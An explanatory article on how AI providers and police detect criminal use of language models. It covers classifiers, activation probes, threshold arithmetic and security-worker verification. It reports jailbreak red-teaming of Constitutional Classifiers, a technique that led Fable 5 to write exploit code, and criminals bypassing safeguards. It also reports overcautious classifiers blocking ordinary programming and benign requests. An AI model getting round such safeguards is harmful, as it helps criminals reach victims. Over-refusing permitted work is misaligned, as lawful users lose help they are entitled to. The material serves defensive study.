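# Detecting criminal use of AI when the systems are opaque

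## How crimes committed with AI escape notice

Detecting criminal use of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out when someone has used an AI model to prepare or commit a crime, such as writing malicious software (malware), running scams, sorting stolen data or forging identities. Companies that run AI models do much of the detection because they hold the records of what customers asked for. Police, security firms and victims also do some.

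Criminal use of AI is hard to detect mainly because the systems are opaque, meaning that the person who needs to check a system cannot see how it works or what it is being used for. A fraud victim, a detective and an engineer at an AI company may each lack different information about the same crime.

### How a language model works and how people reach it

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list passes through a series of layers. In each layer, the model multiplies the numbers by its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks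 one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A model's weights are the same for every customer, whether the request is for a recipe or a computer virus, so any internal trace of a particular misuse has to be in the activations, which change with each prompt. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer produces more than 650,000 activations for a single token, and none of them is labeled.

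Most people use a model through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and gives customers access. Some customers sign in to an app and type. Others write software that sends requests through a programming interface (API), using a secret access key that identifies the paying account. That account may belong to a business with thousands of users who never deal with the provider. Coding agents such as Claude Code also rely on the provider's servers, and one typed instruction can lead them to take hundreds of steps. The model proposes a command, a program on the user's machine runs it, and the result goes back to the model as new text.

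Anyone can instead download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, so no request leaves the machine.

### Four ways a crime stays hidden

Engineers cannot yet reliably tell what a model is doing from its activations. Suppose a customer asks for a program that collects the passwords saved in a web browser. The model may well compute something that corresponds to theft while it writes the code, but an engineer who looks at the activations sees only columns of decimals. Interpretability research tries to explain what a model computes internally and why it gives its outputs. One of its tools is the probe, a small classifier that engineers train to detect something, such as a harmful request, from activations. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once, that people can try to name. Probes are already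 in use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has extended its probes to cover more signs of high-risk cyber activity.

Conversations with a model are also private. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of conversations, each worded differently for its target. The victims, and any bank or detective who later reads the messages, can't see the prompts behind them.

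When offenders run a model offline, no provider receives their requests, so none can refuse or report them. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the latest cybercrime assessment from the European Union's police agency, describes offenders who produce synthetic images of child sexual abuse on offline models, which lets them avoid content moderation.

Even someone who can read a whole request may not be able to tell what it is for. Security testers and criminal hackers ask many of the same questions, and a request that serves both is called dual use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of case studies, describes an attacker who broke into companies and extorted them, but who also claimed to have collected lawful rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of them for reporting security flaws. A request to examine either company's systems could have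 led to the reward, the extortion or both. The account behind a request can also mislead, because criminals sometimes use stolen access keys.

These obstacles need different remedies, and interpretability helps directly with only one of them. A complete explanation of a model's activations would show how the model interpreted the text it received, which might reveal a hint of bad intent that a simpler filter had missed. It could not show whether the user had permission to test the network if the text didn't establish that, and it would not help a provider whose model was running on someone else's computer.

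### Who can see what

The table sets out the usual position of four parties. The auditor is an outside specialist who checks whether a provider's detection works.

| | Provider | Victim | Police | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Yes, for as long as it keeps them | No | Through a legal demand, if records still exist, or on a seized device | Only what the provider shares |
| Activations | Yes, on its own servers | No | Not in ordinary investigations | Only if the provider grants access |
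| Identity of the user | Account, payment and network details, which may be false or stolen | Often only a false name | Provider's records combined with other evidence | Usually not |
| Harm done | Seldom, unless the conversation contains signs of it | Yes, but often not the part AI played | Yes, after a complaint or a seizure | Only through other people's reports |
| Use of a downloaded model | No | Only its results | After seizing the device | No |

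Data from online services is often gone by the time investigators ask for it, according to Europol. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and replies after processing them. Anthropic, however, requires queries to its Fable model to be kept for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. In the United States, an agency can ask a company to preserve data for 90 days, but Anthropic says such a request does not by itself oblige it to disclose anything.

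### Terms for judging a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and a person decides what to do with it. A text classifier is a model that scores how likely a request or reply is to break a rule. A detector raises an alert when the score is above a set level, called the threshold.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. The base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is 1%. If a detector flags 8 of the 10 harmful requests, its detection rate (also called recall) is 80%. If it also flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones, its false positive rate is 10%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a request generally raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Because careful checks cost money, providers often build a cascade, in which a cheap detector screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a costlier one.

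### What 832 banned accounts show

The study by Guru and colleagues, which Anthropic published in June 2026, gives the most detailed public picture of criminals using a commercial model. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found them. From all the accounts banned for such activity that year, the researchers chose those with enough detail about the malicious work to classify it closely.

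The activity on each account was summarized, and the methods described in each summary were matched to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that security teams use to name what attackers do. The catalogue groups methods ("techniques") under 14 broader aims ("tactics"). This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

The accounts used Claude mostly to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it to develop malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code so that security software would miss them. Far fewer used it for work inside a network they had already breached. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) sought help with lateral movement, moving from the first compromised computer to others on the same network.

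The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It adds together three parts: the profile of the person or group behind the account, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the observed or possible impact. The total places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

The researchers chose to add the parts of the score rather than multiply them. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues give the example of a novice who experiments with a coding agent, meaning no harm, and ends up with an exploit that can spread by itself. With invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, intent might be 0, and the model's contribution and the possible impact 0.9 each. The product is 0, while the sum is 1.8 out of 3. The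 researchers wanted such cases to stay visible, along with those where someone has built working malware but no victim has yet appeared. The resulting score measures how much attention its designers think a case deserves, and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

On this scale, the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. The signs that investigators have traditionally relied on were much weaker indicators of a high score. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (r = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and scores did not differ measurably between people using the chat app, the API or a coding agent. Skill also made little difference to how many techniques people used. Anthropic's own summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), puts the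 average at about 16 for the least skilled actors and about 20 for the most skilled.

Similarly, even a complete list of techniques would not have distinguished the highest-scoring group, which ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group scored 100, the maximum, but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software around Claude Code that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction.

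The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. Observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid user accounts inside a system, rose by 8.9%, while phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get in, fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are taking AI deeper into live operations, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

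### Why caught accounts say little about the rest

That concession deserves more weight than the study gives it. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that left enough detail to classify. A change in which accounts Anthropic catches, or in how much detail they leave, can therefore look like a change in criminal activity.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 criminal accounts operate in each of two successive six-month periods, 400 at medium risk or above and 600 at low risk, and nothing about them changes. In the first period, the provider catches 15% of the riskier accounts (60) and 20% of the low-risk ones (120), so the riskier accounts make up 33% of those caught. The provider then improves its detectors for serious attacks. In the second period, it catches 38% of the riskier accounts (152) and still 20% of the low-risk ones (120).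 The riskier accounts now make up 56% of those caught, which reproduces the whole published rise without any change in criminal behavior.

If the detector became about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, that would produce the entire increase, whatever the true mix of accounts. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its detection improved, if at all. The shift towards work inside breached networks fits the researchers' reading, but it comes from the same caught accounts, and better detection of such work would produce the same shift. The score also draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers. If those changed during the year, they could have affected both which accounts entered the sample and how high they scored. A real increase in risk still seems likely, given how much more capable coding agents became over the period, but its size is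 uncertain.

The sample is even less able to show how much crime went uncaught. If a provider catches 832 offenders, they could be 80% of a population of 1,040 or 1% of 83,200, and the 832 files would look the same either way. The study also cannot support its statement that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, because it reports shares of a selected group without counting the population that group came from. Estimating the missed cases requires other methods, such as planting test cases with known answers.

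Anthropic's counts of banned accounts do not measure crime, because they cover violations of all its policies, including its rules on which countries it serves. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, and the July update of the same page reports 11.4 million in the following six months. This nearly eightfold increase suggests that the number of bans can depend strongly on factors other than the number of criminals, including enforcement.

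Mishcon de Reya argues that Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. This is plausible, though the firm offers no measurement. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho found that at the end of 2025 ordinary criminals still relied mostly on commercial models whose safeguards they had bypassed, and that the uncensored models available for download were weaker. This suggests that a good deal of AI-assisted crime was still passing through some company's servers, though not necessarily Anthropic's.

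Published case studies are more selective. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 collection are the most notable and novel it has found, and are not typical. They are good evidence of what criminals can do with a model, but not of how most criminals use one.

### What official crime figures count

Victims' reports should correct for this, since they do not depend on a provider catching anyone. The FBI's complaint centre began counting AI-related complaints in 2025. They made up 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints it recorded that year (2.2%) and $893 million of the nearly $20.9 billion in losses (4.3%).

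The FBI counts complaints that mention AI. Each complaint has one crime type, such as extortion or investment fraud, and may also carry descriptors used for tracking. The descriptor "AI Related" means only that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The count can therefore include crimes committed without AI and miss crimes committed with it. A complaint about a swindler who promised profits from an "AI trading robot" fits the definition, even if the swindler never used AI. But a victim who spent months exchanging messages with a chatbot, believing it was a person, probably wouldn't mention AI in the complaint, so it wouldn't be counted.

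Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, about 71%. Total losses from investment fraud were more than $8.6 billion, and the FBI takes the difference as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The FBI may well be right, but the difference alone does not prove it, because some of the other frauds presumably used no AI.

Only 42 of the 893 malware complaints mention AI, as do only 16 of the 3,611 complaints about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. Yet Anthropic found 560 accounts developing malware with its models in roughly a year, in a sample that left out many of its bans. The two sets of figures cover different populations, so they can't be turned into a ratio. Still, a mismatch is to be expected, because a company whose files have been locked can see the damage and the ransom note, but neither is likely to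 show whether a person or a model wrote the code.

Many victims never report the crime. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) describes an attempt by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, to account for them. The group estimates that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, more than seven times the reported losses. It puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, also about seven times the FBI's figure. If the group scaled up the FBI's figure, as the similar ratios suggest, its AI estimate accounts for victims who stayed silent but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

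There are fewer figures for Europe. Europol describes how criminals use AI, including voice chatbots that screen potential fraud victims before a human operator takes over, but its cybercrime assessment gives no total for AI-enabled offences. The assessment is mainly qualitative and draws chiefly on intelligence from major investigations that Europol supported in 2025, so it too starts from cases already detected. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats* reports that Europol's broader survey, the *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), came with a warning that AI lets gangs expand their scams more cheaply and makes them harder to detect. That warning is a judgement about the direction of organised crime and does not measure how many offences involve AI.

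## Screening requests when crime is rare

A provider can first notice a crime when the request arrives. A large provider receives far more requests than its staff could read, so text classifiers screen them first. Nearly all requests are harmless, so even an accurate classifier can raise many more false alerts than true ones. Some lawful requests have the same wording as criminal ones, and for those the provider has to find out who is asking.

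### Building a text classifier

Screening starts with a written policy on which requests count as harmful. For its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited use includes writing ransomware and removing stolen data from a victim's devices. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a hired tester attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk dual use, and fixing a known flaw is benign. Anthropic set out to block the first two groups entirely on Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, and it also blocks a large fraction of the third group.

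Fraud and scams fall outside these classifiers unless they involve malware or some other cyber element. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics. Investment fraud caused most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, so readers can infer little from a cyber classifier's performance about detection of the crimes that cost victims most.

Next, engineers need labelled examples. Real criminal requests are scarce and private, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a model to write examples. They drew up a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. A model without the usual training to refuse then produced requests and replies of each kind. The researchers varied these by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They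 also collected harmless conversations from contractors. Harmless examples are needed because a classifier trained only on weapons chemistry may flag homework about acids.

Engineers can then give a general-purpose model the policy and ask it for a verdict, or they can train a model on the examples. A prompt is quicker to change, but training can make a classifier more robust and allow a smaller, cheaper model to do the job. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) compared prompting and training on open-weight Qwen3 models. Training on conversations about cyberattacks also made the models better at spotting dangerous actions by AI agents, with 75% of the improvement that training directly on that task would have given.

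Training had side effects, however. A trained classifier began to flag chemical harms and misinformation even when asked only about cyberattacks. When the researchers changed the question to whether the user was French, it still answered yes to harmful requests. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both faults, but a provider that amends its policy still needs to test whether its classifier follows the new version.

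The engineers also have to choose a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one for requests and one for replies. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives.

Finally, the provider decides what to do after an alert. It can block the reply, log the session for later analysis, or escalate the session to a human reviewer or a check that uses more compute. The reply classifier that Sharma and colleagues built updates its score after every token, so the system can stop an answer halfway through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a milder response, in which a less capable model answers instead when Fable 5's biology classifier fires.

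### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic designed their system to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did not target ordinary crime, but their tests show the drawbacks of strong screening in early 2025.

They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Across all attempts, the best participant got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to only six questions. A fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it, made one report look like a success.

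The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. To improve it, the researchers added many more harmless examples, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model. In an automated test, the improved version stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model's own training alone stopped 14%. It raised the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to computing costs.

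The human attackers had attacked the prototype, so their failure is not direct evidence about the system that uses less compute. The increase in refusals was about 19 conversations out of 5,000, so few that chance alone could put the true increase anywhere between roughly 0.2% and 0.6%. Anthropic has since replaced the first design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that evaded it and describes the replacement, a cascade that includes probes and flags 0.05% of traffic.

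### Why most alerts are false

A classifier's detection rate and false positive rate do not by themselves show how many of its alerts are correct. That share, which statisticians call precision, is the number of harmful cases flagged divided by the number of all cases flagged, and it also depends on the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate (harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases) and *f* the false positive rate (harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases), then

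precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A hypothetical provider has 10 million sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is criminal. Its classifier detects 90% of the criminal sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. A second check of every alert keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| Invented example | Criminal sessions | Harmless sessions | Criminal share |
|---|---|---|---|
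| All sessions | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first check | 900 | 49,995 | 1.8% |
| Kept by the second check | 810 | 500 | 62% |

The second check helps so much because each alert multiplies the odds that a session is criminal. Those odds start at 1 to 9,999. The first check flags criminal sessions 180 times as often as harmless ones (90% ÷ 0.5%), so an alert raises the odds to about 1 to 56. An alert from the second check multiplies them by another 90 (90% ÷ 1%), to about 1.6 to 1. To reach even odds with a single check, the provider would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, less than a fiftieth of the first check's 0.5%.

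However, the two checks together miss 190 of the 1,000 criminal sessions, including 100 that the second check cannot recover because the first one never flagged them.

The calculation also assumes that the second check removes 99% of the false alerts it receives. Those alerts come from the harmless sessions that most resemble crime, such as a lesson on how ransomware spreads, and a second classifier trained on similar examples may well make the same mistakes. If it kept half of the false alerts, 810 true alerts would remain among about 25,000 false ones, and only 3% of the remaining alerts would be correct. If it were an exact copy of the first check, it would keep every alert. A provider should therefore measure the second check on alerts from the first, and give it different information where possible.

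Shared mistakes cause a different problem when either of two classifiers can block a request on its own. The second classifier is meant to catch what the first misses, but it adds nothing if both miss the same requests. Sharma and colleagues tested the pair they built by replaying a sample of attacks. About 14% succeeded without classifiers, 2% with the request classifier alone and 0.5% with both, so the reply classifier must have caught some attacks that the request classifier missed.

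### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alert. Suppose a classifier's score is the true probability *p* that a request is harmful, a missed case does harm *M* and a false alert does harm *F*. Flagging is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alert, the provider should flag any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Closing an account harms an innocent customer more than sending one question to a weaker model, so it calls for a higher threshold. Real scores are seldom true probabilities, and nobody can measure the harm of a missed crime exactly, but the rule explains why one provider may need several thresholds.

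It also explains why a provider might block requests that it believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that the company blocks so that fewer harmful ones slip through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and said at launch that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If even 1% of the invented provider's sessions triggered a block, that would be 100,000 sessions, of which at most 1,000 could be criminal. A block of this kind is a precaution, and is very weak evidence about the person who typed the request.

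Fable 5 soon showed how hard it can be to keep a threshold steady under pressure. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models could produce the same results. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

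Lawful users notice such choices quickly. SC Media reported complaints that an earlier model, Opus 4.7, had flagged ordinary programming, structural biology and teaching materials on cybersecurity.

Moving a classifier's threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic tried to build a better one for biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in detail which harmless uses to exempt, consulted experts, made new training data and retrained. In its tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no detection rate, so we don't know how many dangerous requests the classifier now misses. *Claude Mythos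 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before, but the 55% figure doesn't show how many dangerous requests they miss either.

### Requests with the same words and different purposes

Better training cannot help when the lawful and the criminal request are the same. These invented pairs show how little the wording may differ.

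| Lawful sender | Criminal sender | The fact that matters |
|---|---|---|
| "Which devices on our network still use factory passwords?" | "Which devices on this network still use factory passwords?" | Whether the sender may test the network |
| "Write a fake delivery notice for our staff security test." | "Write a fake delivery notice for a staff security test." | Whether an employer ordered the test |
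| "Our antivirus missed this file. Explain what it does." | "My antivirus missed this file. Explain what it does." | Whether the sender wants to remove the file or reuse it |
| "Sort these customer records by account balance." | "Sort these customer records by account balance." | Whether someone stole the records |

A text classifier computes its score from the words, so the same words get the same score whoever sends them. If lawful and criminal senders are equally likely to write a text, seeing it doesn't change the odds that the sender is a criminal. If 2% of the people who send a certain request are criminals, no reader can infer more than a 2% chance of crime from the request alone. Small differences in wording, such as "our" in place of "this", might help for a while, but criminals can easily copy them.

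This limit applies only where criminal and legitimate requests overlap. Somebody who asks for a ransom note addressed to a named hospital reveals a good deal about their intent, and a long conversation usually reveals more than a single question. But much of what criminals ask for is also everyday work for security staff. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts in their sample used the most common techniques, including ways of avoiding detection, at roughly the same rates.

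Anthropic's policy is to block whole kinds of work, which avoids the question of intent. Anthropic says that whether high-risk dual-use work is legitimate depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It expected to keep blocking such work on Fable 5 until it had a better way to limit access to people it could trust.

### Verifying security workers

Anthropic and OpenAI now relax their safeguards for security workers who pass checks on their identity and work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that this is needed because the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Customers who pass the checks may use the same underlying model as other customers, but with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same model, with Fable open to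 everyone and Mythos available through verification.

The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and on the overview that OpenAI gives of its trusted access program, now called Daybreak Access.

| Level of access | Who can apply | What the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organizations on paid plans | Photo ID, plus registration details for organizations; the applicant's security work; account security |
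| Anthropic: Red Team | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence such as a professional accreditation or a redacted test report, and stricter controls that include staff background checks |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, in a review conducted with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | Identity, intended use and risk; individuals also need a physical security key |
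| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations, with occasional exceptions | Separate approval with stronger verification and access controls |

For individuals, OpenAI's identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Both programs turn away some people who do lawful work. Neither company normally lets independent penetration testers apply for the level intended for penetration testing. Anthropic may refuse an organization if it cannot confirm what the organization does, or if local law could force the organization to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which could affect firms that help the police investigate cybercrime. OpenAI excludes anyone under 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region.

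Verification can also approve the wrong person. It establishes who applicants are and what they have done before, but permission to test a system applies only to a particular job. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but a team confirms this when it applies, before most of the tests have been planned. A good record also doesn't prove good conduct. The extortionist in Anthropic's case study claimed to have earned lawful rewards for reporting security flaws, and Defense Access is meant partly for people who earn such rewards.

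Approved accounts are also worth stealing, so both companies require stronger sign-in methods. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer accept API keys, which thieves can copy. Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI admitted to a technical fault in its verification of individual Daybreak Blue users, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

For these reasons, both companies keep watching the people they approve. At every level, Anthropic bans extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also normally requires members to let it retain their data, with exceptions for some organizations. OpenAI monitors use and keeps some safeguards. In TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI concedes that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse.

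Verification also changes the base rate. Suppose users ask for help with penetration testing in 10,000 sessions, of which 100, or 1%, are criminal. If 90% of the lawful sessions move to verified accounts and all the criminal ones stay unverified, 990 lawful sessions and 100 criminal ones remain, so the criminal share of unverified sessions rises to about 9%. The same classifier's alerts about these sessions are then much more likely to be correct. Among verified users, the criminal share falls and alerts are less likely to be correct, because any criminals who pass the checks are very few among thousands of lawful users. Those criminals also face weaker safeguards.

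## Reading the model's internal activity to flag misuse

A text classifier is a separate model that has to process every request from the beginning. A probe avoids most of that work by using activations that the customer's model has already computed to answer the request. It adds so little computation that a provider can score every token of every conversation. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection AI, which makes the Beam model, have all built such probes. Their tests suggest that a good probe can match a text classifier on some kinds of traffic, but that it often works best when followed by a text classifier.

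### From activations to an alert

The simplest design is the linear probe. Engineers pick a layer, often near the middle of the model, and record the list of activations there for each token. The probe has one weight for every activation in the list, plus a constant *b*. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

Suppose a layer had only three activations per token, and for one token they were 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0. With weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.2 and a constant of −0.3, the score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.0. Real layers have many more activations. Beam has 5,120 per token at each layer.

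A standard formula, *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 2 becomes 88%, and a score of −1 becomes 27%. The probe then combines the results for each token into one result for the whole text, for instance by taking the average or the maximum. It raises an alert if that result is above the threshold.

To set the probe's weights, engineers first run labelled examples through the model and record the activations. The probe starts with arbitrary weights, and each prediction it makes receives a penalty. For a harmful example, the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of harm, so a prediction of 88% gives a penalty of 0.13 and a prediction of 27% gives 1.31. Software repeatedly adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the total penalty and leaves the model unchanged. A probe can work on an opaque model because nobody needs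 to know what any single activation means.

### Why averaging fails on long inputs

A harmful request may take up one line in a very long file. Suppose ten consecutive tokens score +5 each, a probability of more than 99%, and the other 9,990 tokens score −1. The average is

(10 × 5 + 9,990 × (−1)) ÷ 10,000 = −0.994,

which converts to 27%, the same as for a file with nothing harmful in it. In a request of only 20 tokens, the same ten would bring the average to +2, or 88%. A probe that engineers test only on short requests can therefore look perfectly sound. If the probe instead averages every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest of those averages, it gets +5 for both texts.

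Some probes use attention, which means they calculate how much each token should count. This is of limited help. Even if the ten suspicious tokens each counted 20 times as much as the other tokens, the weighted average over the long file would still be about −0.88.

Keeping the highest score also has a drawback: it causes more false alerts on longer texts, which have more places where a harmless phrase can score high by accident. Suppose each ten-token run of harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. A 1,000-token request then has about a 0.1% chance of causing a false alert, while a million-token request has a 63% chance. A provider whose customers upload whole codebases needs a probe that avoids both errors.

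### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (January 2026) reported how several probe designs handled this problem. They trained the probes on activations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks.

The training data contained short requests and conversations of several turns, some harmful and some harmless. It also included ambiguous requests that resemble attacks but that security experts had judged lawful, such as a question about how intruders carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The researchers set each threshold using only short requests. They then tested the probes on new examples of every kind of input in the training data, and on three kinds of attack and one kind of harmless input that were absent from it. They made the long inputs by surrounding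 short requests with public code, and the harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The table compares the simple averaging probe with the design the researchers selected for further work and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify text.

| Test | In training data? | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | |
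| Ordinary short requests | Yes | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ambiguous short requests | Yes | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations of several turns | Yes | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary requests in long inputs | No | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short requests | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks in long inputs | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
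| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly written jailbreaks | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in long inputs, as expected from the arithmetic. An attention probe trained on the same short inputs missed 87.9% of these attacks. Adding long inputs to the training data cut that figure to 1.3% but raised the cost of training 22-fold, because the activations for a full set of million-token inputs do not fit in the processors' memory.

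The selected probe caught 97% of the long attacks, although its training included no long examples. It transforms each token's activations with a small neural network, then uses ten sets of attention weights to compute weighted averages within a ten-token window. The window slides along the text, and the probe keeps the highest result. A simpler probe, which tracked a running average and kept its peak, caught 98.3% of the long attacks. But it also flagged 13.6% of ordinary long inputs and 75.4% of the harmless security conversations, which would make it unusable on its own.

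The selected probe did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on ambiguous requests, flagging about half as many. It also flagged fewer harmless conversations, but the evidence for this is limited. Every published percentage for that test is a multiple of one sixty-first, so the test probably used only 61 conversations, of which the probe flagged seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged twelve. The probe was clearly worse at recognising conversations that began innocently and turned harmful, missing about a quarter of them. These conversations matter a great deal for detecting crime because an offender can spread a project over many requests.

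Kramár and colleagues also combined the errors into one figure, counting a false alert on an ordinary request as ten times as serious as a missed attack because attacks are rare in real traffic. This weighted error was 2.6% for the selected probe, 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.2% for the averaging probe. Because of the weighting, these figures are not the shares of cases that each system got wrong, and a probe can miss nearly all the attacks in long inputs and still have an error of 6.2%.

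The choice of design affected the error much more than the random starting point for training did. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points. The median run of the averaging probe had a combined error of 6.4%, compared with 2.5% for the median run of the best design. Picking the most promising starting point typically reduced the error by only 0.3 percentage points. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs automatically, tried about 2,500 designs and found one that performed about as well as the selected probe.

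Google has since put such probes into its public Gemini services. The tests covered only user inputs, so they do not show how well a probe would detect harm partway through a reply. Like the text classifiers, these probes remain weak against adversaries who adapt to them.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A provider can combine a probe with a text classifier. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade by giving the selected probe two thresholds. The probe cleared requests that scored below the lower threshold and flagged those that scored above the higher one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the requests in between.

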